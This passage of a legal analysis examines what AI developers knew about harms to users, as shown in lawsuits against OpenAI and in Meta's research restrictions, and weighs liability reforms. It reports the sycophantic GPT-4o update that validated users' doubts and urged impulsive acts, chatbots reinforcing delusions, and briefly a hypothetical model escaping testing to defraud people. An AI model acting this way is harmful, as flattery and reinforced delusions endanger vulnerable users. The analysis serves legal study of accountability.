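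Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) adds that OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". This accusation could matter if the plaintiff seeks punitive damages or claims that OpenAI misled the public, but it does not show what the company knew about ChatGPT's effect on its users.

The eight October complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the main charge is deception. The states cite whistleblowers to show that OpenAI should have known about the dangers while it advertised ChatGPT as safe. They also cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face intrusion, which are much less relevant to a child's conversations with a chatbot. In a deception claim, the date that matters is when OpenAI made the statement, so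 an internal warning from March 2026 can't make a 2025 advertisement knowingly false.

Some plaintiffs allege class-wide knowledge more directly. In a complaint for Jacob Irwin, who spent 63 days in psychiatric facilities, Tech Justice Law (2025) alleges that OpenAI knew its design "would cause some users to suffer depression and psychosis". In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. The estimate proves that OpenAI knew many vulnerable people were using ChatGPT, but not that ChatGPT had made them ill. A plaintiff injured earlier would also need to know when OpenAI first had such figures.

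### The over-agreeable GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become too sycophantic. On 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the updated model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and that such behaviour could raise mental-health concerns. The company thought one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

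Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured this kind of flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' reactions and later described that as "the wrong call".

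Outsiders know about the testers' doubts only because OpenAI chose to describe them. A lawyer can use OpenAI's account to identify a decision, an approximate date and a group of witnesses, but the testers' original comments could be much stronger or weaker evidence than the summary. OpenAI says that some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style than about sycophancy. A comment that the model had praised someone for stopping their medication would be very strong evidence that OpenAI had notice of a danger to health, while a complaint about too many exclamation marks would be weak evidence.

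Someone harmed during those few days could argue that OpenAI had a reason to wait and that waiting would have done little harm. Adam's parents can't make that argument, because he died two weeks before the update. Florida's complaint lists Adam among the people who used GPT-4o, then quotes OpenAI's admission about "overly supportive but disingenuous" replies without mentioning that the admission concerned a version released after his death. OpenAI's account could still help his parents, because it says the company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and their lawyers should find out how long.

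The account is good evidence of actual knowledge for later injuries. In August 2025 OpenAI also acknowledged that GPT-4o had fallen short in recognising signs of delusion and its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The company didn't retire the model until February 2026.

### An account that OpenAI closed and reopened

Edelson's *Complaint* (2026), which the law firm filed that April for Jane Doe, concerns what OpenAI knew about her former boyfriend. Doe alleges that GPT-4o persuaded him that he had discovered a cure for sleep apnoea and that powerful people were watching him. She says he then used GPT-4o to write fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family and colleagues.

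| Date | What Doe alleges | What OpenAI could have learned |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August 2025 | An automated system flagged the man for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. OpenAI closed his account and rejected his appeal | He might be planning mass violence |
| 29 August | OpenAI reopened the account and apologised for closing it | Whatever a second review found |
| Around 31 August | He sent OpenAI's safety team disordered emails and a link to a report naming Doe | He seemed unwell and fixated on her |
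| 13 November | Doe told OpenAI that he was stalking her and asked it to ban him | He was using ChatGPT to harass her |
| 14 November | OpenAI's support desk called her report "extremely serious and troubling" | Someone had probably read it |
| Late December to early January | He threatened her by voicemail and text | Nothing, unless it was watching the account |

A single automated flag gives a company reason to review an account, but only weak notice that the user is dangerous. Suppose that 1,000 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning violence, and that a classifier catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 900 dangerous people and about 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged users will be dangerous. Many flags on one account are stronger notice. Adam's parents allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for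 self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence.

In Doe's case, OpenAI apparently did review the account, and reached opposite conclusions on consecutive days. She alleges that a member of its safety staff reviewed the account before reopening it, and that it then contained conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". But she hasn't seen the chat logs and knows of these events mainly from emails the man copied to her. Her evidence for the two titles is a screenshot he sent around 25 September, four weeks after the review. OpenAI's logs would show whether those conversations existed on 29 August.

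The flag also concerned a different danger from the one that occurred. The man had been writing at length about babies suffocating in the womb, and a classifier might have mistaken that for an interest in chemical weapons. If so, the reviewer could have been right that he wasn't building a weapon but still careless in ignoring signs that he was seriously ill.

Doe's own report in November is the best evidence of notice because OpenAI wouldn't have had to infer anything. It named both people, described what he was doing and went to an address that OpenAI uses for safety complaints.

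Doe's case is harder to make because the notice was strongest after much of the harm had happened. By November the man had been harassing her with ChatGPT's help for seven months. The later threats came by voicemail and text, which he could send without a chatbot. He did use ChatGPT to encode one message, but free tools can do the same. Doe argues that GPT-4o kept reinforcing the beliefs behind the threats, so banning him might have stopped them. The chat logs after 13 November should show whether that is plausible.

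A court will also have to decide whether negligent entrustment applies to an online account, since the doctrine developed for physical things such as cars and guns. Its reasoning arguably fits an account better than a car, because OpenAI could have revoked the account at any moment.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at her former school, and then herself. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety team had flagged her conversations about gun violence in June 2025, but the company didn't alert the police. The province alleges that safety staff recommended alerting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them.

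If that is true, British Columbia has stronger evidence of knowledge than Doe has for August. In her case, whoever reopened the account may have believed that the flag was wrong. At Tumbler Ridge, employees had allegedly assessed the danger and wanted to act, and the people who ran the company made the decision, so nobody would need to argue about imputing knowledge to the company.

The allegation is based on what whistleblowers told the *Wall Street Journal*, so the province will want the written recommendation and the leaders' reply. OpenAI has said that it banned the account and considered telling the police, but didn't see a credible and imminent plan to hurt anyone. The reply would look very different if the leaders discussed the evidence and the user's privacy than if they worried about publicity. The province would also have to show that the police could have prevented an attack that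 was eight months away.

*B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) noted in September that no court had ever applied a duty to warn the police to an AI company. By then OpenAI had filed dozens of motions to dismiss the suits from victims and their families (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that British Columbia's premier called OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation disgraceful, but the withdrawal proves nothing about what the company knew in June 2025.

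### OpenAI's defences

When OpenAI answered the Raines' complaint in November 2025, it relied partly on its terms of use, which require parental consent for users under 18, forbid attempts to bypass safety measures and tell users not to treat ChatGPT's replies as their only source of truth. The terms may reduce what a user can recover, but a rule against a kind of misuse also shows that the company foresaw it. Florida alleges that the free version didn't check anyone's age. The terms can't bind Doe or the families in Tumbler Ridge, who are suing over what someone else did with ChatGPT.

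OpenAI also blamed Adam's death on his misuse of the product. Courts traditionally treated suicide and deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation because the person chose to act, but they make an exception where the defendant should have guarded against that very act. Notice about a particular user can therefore help prove causation as well as breach.

OpenAI cites the lack of such notice in its defence against a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company says it couldn't have known what the gunman planned. Florida alleges that he asked ChatGPT how many victims would make him notorious and when the student union was busiest. If no employee saw those questions, they are like the hospital agent's unread log, and the widow suing OpenAI would have to prove that a reasonable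 company would have caught them in time. OpenAI has also raised a free-speech defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, which could defeat her claim whatever the company knew.

On causation, OpenAI says that Adam had thought about suicide long before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot told him to seek help more than 100 times. This is a serious argument, since some people would have died whatever a chatbot said to them. But his parents can also ask why, if the software responded to signs of danger that many times, OpenAI hadn't designed it to end the conversation or alert someone.

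Improved safeguards and test scores help OpenAI mostly against claims over injuries that happened after the improvements. Its spokesperson responded to the eight states by citing parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, according to Xinhua. Florida says the parental controls arrived in September 2025, five months after Adam's death. The June 2026 update that improved GPT-5.5 Instant's replies in simulated self-harm conversations is evidence of care towards someone who used it in July. Someone harmed in May could ask whether OpenAI could have made the improvement sooner, although the rule on later repairs may limit how a plaintiff can use the update.

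### What a court has held about knowledge

The best-known ruling is the 21 May 2025 order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer. The companies had asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim.

On that assumption, Conway held that Character Technologies owed its users a duty of care because releasing its chatbot to the public had created a foreseeable risk. A risk to users in general was enough, so Sewell's mother didn't have to show at that point that the company knew he was in danger.

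Conway also let her pursue a claim that Google had aided Character Technologies, whose founders had worked on similar technology at Google. That claim required actual knowledge, which Conway accepted Google might have had, given the allegation that its internal research had found the technology too dangerous to release. The ruling helps plaintiffs who have an internal warning about an earlier version of a product, though they would still have to prove their allegations.

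Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what either company had known. The settlement isn't an admission.

In California, many of the suits against OpenAI have been combined into a coordinated proceeding, No. 5431. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 of them on 1 December, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. Coordination should make class-wide knowledge easier to prove, because the same testers' comments on GPT-4o could serve every plaintiff who used that version. Evidence that OpenAI had notice about a particular user will still have to come from that user's own account in each case.

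## Whether liability for recorded findings discourages testing

Much of the evidence against OpenAI in these cases comes from its own tests, logs and reports. Another developer might conclude that knowing less would be legally safer. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, write that candour is "good for safety but terrible for litigation", and expect companies' lawyers to push for less of it. This is a forecast in a news column, but the reasoning behind it predates AI.

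### The argument step by step

The argument starts from the fact that testing creates knowledge. If nobody had simulated an overcrowded week, the hospital agent's developer wouldn't have known in May that the agent pushed heart patients down the list. Customer complaints will eventually reveal a common fault, but a rare one may stay hidden unless someone looks for it.

The next step in the argument is that knowing about a fault raises the developer's legal exposure. That knowledge can raise the standard of care, set an earlier date of notice and support punitive damages. Ramakrishnan adds that test records may help plaintiffs prove causation. But the record usually poses little legal risk to a developer that fixes the faults it finds. This step is most convincing when a finding is ambiguous or the fault is very expensive to fix.

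The argument concludes that a developer gains by testing less, writing less down or publishing less. These choices have different legal effects.

| Choice | What the developer may gain | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Test less | It has no actual knowledge of the fault | A jury may find that it should have tested |
| Write less down | Plaintiffs have fewer documents to show a jury | Staff still know and can testify, and the developer can't prove its own care |
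| Publish less | Fewer injured people learn that they may have a claim | The records may still emerge in discovery, and the developer can't say that it warned users |

Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a one-in-ten chance of finding a fault that would cause $30 million of injuries. A $5 million repair would prevent them all. Testing costs the developer $1.5 million on average, including the repair. Skipping the test costs other people $3 million on average, so the test is worth running.

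But the developer pays that $3 million only if courts hold it liable. If it cares only about money, it will test when it thinks the chance of liability is above 50%. If plaintiffs in other cases would also use the test records, adding $1 million to its expected costs, the chance would have to be above 83%.

Ramakrishnan thinks it would be a mistake to assume either that AI companies act only from narrow self-interest or that they are much more altruistic than other manufacturers.

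Rane, in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, adds that others can't easily find the failures a developer doesn't test for. People expect an AI system that sounds human to understand the world as they do, so they can't predict its stranger mistakes. The developer could discover many of these mistakes by testing, but Rane argues that it has little incentive to do so or to share the results.

The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini publish system cards that report tests of how their models might go wrong, so Rane is wrong to claim that they publish no such tests. Fear of liability hasn't stopped these companies from testing, though it may affect which tests they choose.

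### Evidence from social media

The best-documented dispute over whether a company avoided knowledge involves Meta. Vanian (2026) reports in *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* that Meta, then called Facebook, hired social scientists over a decade ago to study its effects on users. Their findings later helped the people suing the company.

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in how they designed and ran their platforms, according to Bloomberg Law's *How a Social Media Trial Verdict Threatens Big Tech* (2026). A day earlier, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking consumer-protection law. The Next Web (2026) reports that the evidence in that trial included internal documents. Meta and YouTube said they would appeal.

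Jason Sattizahn, a researcher at Meta until 2024, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had restricted research into harms (*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, 2025). He alleges that lawyers had to approve research plans, data and reports, and that Meta had some evidence destroyed. He also alleges that Meta made outside contractors hold reports of harm so that it could claim not to know about them.

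In one of his surveys, 44% of people using Meta's virtual-reality headsets reported experiencing some harm in the previous three weeks, ranging from rudeness to sexual advances. He says Meta then removed questions about psychological harm from his research because it thought the answers too "risky" to know. PhilSTAR Life's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025) reports that other researchers alleged the lawyers wanted to "establish plausible deniability".

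Meta disputes this account. In written answers, Sattizahn (2025) quotes a Meta spokesperson saying the disclosures were "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". He replies that six current and former employees made sworn declarations and supplied thousands of pages of documents.

If true, the allegations are good evidence that a company may choose not to know about harm, but weaker evidence that injury lawsuits caused the choice. Sattizahn dates the restrictions to late 2021, when a former employee, Frances Haugen, gave Congress internal research about teenagers. Fear of bad publicity or new legislation could have had the same effect. The alleged use of contractors points most clearly to a legal motive, because the difference between what a company knew and what its contractor knew matters mainly in court. The tactic is also risky, since a court may treat a contractor's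 knowledge as the company's.

The evidence since the verdicts is limited. TechDefused's *Meta loses two jury trials over failure to police platform harms* reports that Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both trials, thinks internal researchers no longer have the freedom they once had. Some technology companies have cut their safety research teams, but perhaps to save money.

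KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, compared internal documents from the American lawsuits with the risk reports that Meta and TikTok file under EU law. It found a consistent gap between the companies' internal data and their public claims. This gap is evidence that companies publish less than they know, but not that they stop collecting data.

The threat of liability has not stopped all AI companies from letting outsiders assess their risks. In October 2026, with dozens of injury suits pending against OpenAI, Anthropic gave six people from METR access to its internal tools and offices. Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, explains that METR will publish its own risk assessments and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in categories set in advance, and METR may say whether it thinks they were justified. But a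 company can be open about the tests it runs and still avoid others, and outsiders can't tell how many it avoided.

### The duty to test

A manufacturer can't escape liability just by choosing not to test its product. Citing *Borel* and *The T.J. Hooper*, the heart patient's family could argue that the hospital agent's developer was negligent in skipping a standard test.

The family must still prove that the test would have prevented the death, which is hard when nobody knows what the test would have found. In *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare* (1999), a breast implant case, a California appeals court refused to recognise a separate duty to carry out long-term tests whose results were unknown.

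Ramakrishnan expects other courts to be more flexible. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court said that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a court may infer that the negligence caused it. This inference would help the family if the developer had skipped a standard scheduling test, because the test exists to catch that kind of failure.

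The duty to test does little about dangers that nobody yet tests for. Rane imagines a hiring tool that has learned to reject student athletes, redheads and people from one postcode. The law doesn't protect these groups from discrimination, so the tool's developer has no particular obligation to test how it treats them.

The hospital agent could have a similarly odd fault, such as moving patients down the list when their notes are unusually short. A developer that finds this through an open-ended search must deal with it, while one that never searched can say that no reasonable developer would have searched. In the earlier calculation, the second developer's chance of liability is close to zero, so it saves money by not testing. The incentive to avoid testing is therefore strongest for research that could reveal new kinds of danger.

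### Deliberate ignorance

Courts sometimes treat a person who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if they knew it. In the leading American authority, the patent case *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a manufacturer copied a competitor's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The US Supreme Court held that this amounted to knowledge. Under its test, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

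English law is similar. In *The Star Sea* (2001), an insurance case about a ship fire, the House of Lords required a suspicion about specific facts and a deliberate decision not to confirm them.

In a letter from Senator Blackburn's office, senators accused Meta of "willful blindness" because researchers had to avoid certain topics and couldn't ask teenagers questions that might bring up dieting or body image. Sattizahn's account is a closer fit for the legal test of willful blindness, because he says Meta removed survey questions when it already had results showing psychological harm.

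A negligence plaintiff can usually rely on constructive knowledge and doesn't need to prove willful blindness, which matters more for fraud or punitive damages. Willful blindness applies only if the developer suspected a particular fault, and a general belief that large models have undiscovered problems probably isn't specific enough. The plaintiff also needs evidence that the developer decided not to look, and a manager who wants to avoid knowledge is unlikely to put that decision in writing.

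### Testing as proof of care

A developer that doesn't test gives up some of the best evidence it could use in its defense. In its answer to the lawsuit by Adam Raine's parents, OpenAI said that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including for effects on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. VandeHei and Allen likewise expect AI companies to argue that they spoke openly about dangers and worked to reduce them.

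This defence works best when the tests went well or the developer responded properly to bad results. A developer can't easily show the jury only its good results, because relying on the tests invites demands for the complete logs. The defence also gives developers little reason to run unusual tests, because a good result on a test nobody expected them to run adds little to their case and a bad one may create a new duty to act.

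Compulsory publication makes it harder for developers to stay silent, but it also has gaps. The American state laws mainly concern catastrophic risks and let developers write their own frameworks, so they wouldn't require a test of how the hospital agent treats short notes. KGI's comparison suggests that even compulsory reports can leave out important internal findings. Ramakrishnan contrasts AI with cars and chemicals, where American regulators can investigate products or require testing.

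Together, these replies make it risky for a developer to skip well-known tests and give it good reasons to keep records of the tests it runs. They give it much less reason to search for dangers that the field hasn't recognised.

### A privilege for safety findings

One proposed remedy is to keep some safety findings out of court. The usual model is the federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. It lets a hospital send its analysis of a medical error to a listed patient-safety organisation, which looks for patterns across hospitals. A patient who sues generally can't obtain the analysis, but can still obtain the original medical records.

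This compromise would be harder to apply to AI. A patient's chart exists because doctors need it for treatment, so the plaintiff still has the basic facts. A developer's test log may exist only because someone was investigating safety. If the privilege covered the log, plaintiffs could lose their best evidence of actual knowledge. If it covered only later analysis, testing would still create the evidence that developers fear.

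A legislature could limit the privilege to exploratory tests that no law or common practice requires, and grant it only if the developer promptly sends the results to a regulator and acts on them. The privilege would then cover the tests developers have least reason to run, though courts would have to decide which tests were exploratory. Courts have faced a similar problem with the 2005 act. In 2017 Florida's highest court held that the act didn't protect incident reports that state law required hospitals to make.

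### Protection for meeting a standard

Another proposal is a safe harbour, which protects a developer from some claims if it meets a set standard. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary scheme run by private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. A developer that met the scheme's heightened standard of care would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of its models. Ball compares this to how fraud victims can't sue a telephone company just because the fraudster used a phone.

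A certified developer would have less to fear from discovering that criminals could misuse its model. But the heart patient's family could still sue, because nobody misused the hospital agent. Ball also accepts that a developer should face liability if its model escapes during testing and defrauds people.

However, a developer may do only what the certificate requires. A standard based on known tests would give developers no reason to look for new dangers, so the certifying body would have to require open-ended searches and keep changing its other tests. Ball would let several certifying bodies compete, which could produce better methods but could also tempt them to win customers by requiring less of developers. The proposal includes safeguards against this.

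Rane would reserve safe harbours for extraordinary or low-risk cases, and prefers a legal presumption that AI behaviour is unpredictable. The developer could rebut it by publishing detailed tests, having independent parties test realistic uses, and letting trusted outsiders check its data and code. The developer would then be worse off staying silent than disclosing. But nobody can test every use of a general-purpose model, and Rane largely leaves the courts to decide how much testing is enough.

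### Strict liability

If a developer has to pay for injuries whether or not it was careless, its liability depends less on what it knew. In the earlier calculation, the chance of liability rises towards 100%, so the developer saves money by testing even when the records add $1 million to its costs. The incentive to test also covers unfamiliar dangers, because the developer can't defend itself by saying that nobody else looked for them.

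Ramakrishnan calls strict liability a partial solution at most. What a developer knew would still affect punitive damages and probably jury awards for pain and suffering. Victims would still have to prove that the model caused their injuries, and strict liability gives a developer even more reason to avoid creating evidence of causation. If only 40% of victims could prove causation, skipping the test would cost the developer $1.2 million, less than the $1.5 million it would spend on testing and repairs.

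Strict liability may also work badly for the largest disasters. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in two ways. Each has a 1% chance of disaster, but one disaster would cost $1 trillion and the other $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence law, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer took reasonable care.

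The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes strict liability only for disasters. Its model bill would apply if a frontier model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused $1 billion of property damage. Victims wouldn't have to prove negligence or a defect.

The bill counts harm from a single event or over any 12 months, while SB 53 counts only single incidents. A model that killed 100 heart patients one at a time within a year could therefore qualify under the bill. If it killed only one, the patient's family would still have to sue for negligence or product liability, and the developer's knowledge would matter as much as it would without the bill.

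### Penalties for not looking

A more direct remedy is to increase liability for developers that don't look for harms. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against a developer that injures someone and didn't take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or didn't hire independent investigators. They could also penalise a developer after a catastrophe if it had omitted a precaution that a comparable developer used. If one company ran an unusual test, others would then be under pressure to run it too.

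The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a second model bill, would treat AI models as products. To decide whether a model was defective, courts would consider whether the developer had tested it for dangerous capabilities, given its testers enough independence and time, and recorded any decision to release the model despite known risks. Complying with a regulation or voluntary standard wouldn't by itself defeat a claim.

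The bill would be toughest on developers that write less down. Developers would have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years after a release. If a developer couldn't produce these records, a court could draw an adverse inference on any matter they would have covered. Unlike the federal rule on lost electronic records, the bill doesn't require proof that the developer destroyed the records on purpose.

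But the bill's standard is "reasonable" testing for "foreseeable" failures, so it also does little about dangers that nobody has thought to test for. Ramakrishnan concludes that changes to liability rules probably can't solve the problem, and that the law must require developers to investigate risks under independent supervision before anyone is hurt. That seems right for unfamiliar dangers, because an outside investigator with a duty to search doesn't save money by finding nothing.

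### What to record after an adverse finding

Under current law, a developer that has found a fault is usually better off with a complete record than a vague one. Suppose the hospital agent's developer had responded properly when it received the contractor's report in May.

| Entry | What the developer might write |
|---|---|
| Result | On 20 May the agent moved an urgent heart patient down the list in 6 of 200 simulated weeks with too few operating rooms |
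| Uncertainty | The true rate in such weeks is probably between 1% and 6%. We don't know how often real hospitals are this crowded |
| People told | The safety manager on 28 May and the release committee on 29 May |
| Options considered | Release unchanged; require a nurse to approve changes for urgent patients; delay a month to retrain the agent |
| Decision | Add nurse approval and retest by 10 June. Don't release if any urgent patient moves without approval |
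| Reasons | Approval takes about a minute and guards against causes we haven't found. Retraining might only teach the agent to pass this test. One engineer preferred to delay |

The developer should also keep the log, the test settings and the exact version of the agent. Staff should write the record at the time and correct mistakes with dated additions, without deleting the original. They should describe what they saw and avoid guessing about legal fault. A jury may remember an exaggeration like "this agent will kill people", while "minor ranking issue" could look like an attempt to hide a danger. Staff should ask for any legal advice in a separate document.

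The engineer's disagreement belongs in the record even though it may help a plaintiff. If the developer leaves it out and the engineer later testifies about it, the omission will look worse than the disagreement. Explaining why the committee thought nurse approval was safer than waiting is more useful than leaving the disagreement out.

If the developer accepts a risk, it should record who bears that risk, whether they know about it and why a stronger precaution wasn't justified. It should also name the person responsible for each action and confirm that they took it. If the developer promises nurse approval in the record but releases the agent without that approval, the record would be very damaging evidence against the developer.

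Finally, the record should state what would make the developer reconsider, such as a hospital reporting that an urgent patient had moved without approval. It should also state who will watch for those reports after the release.
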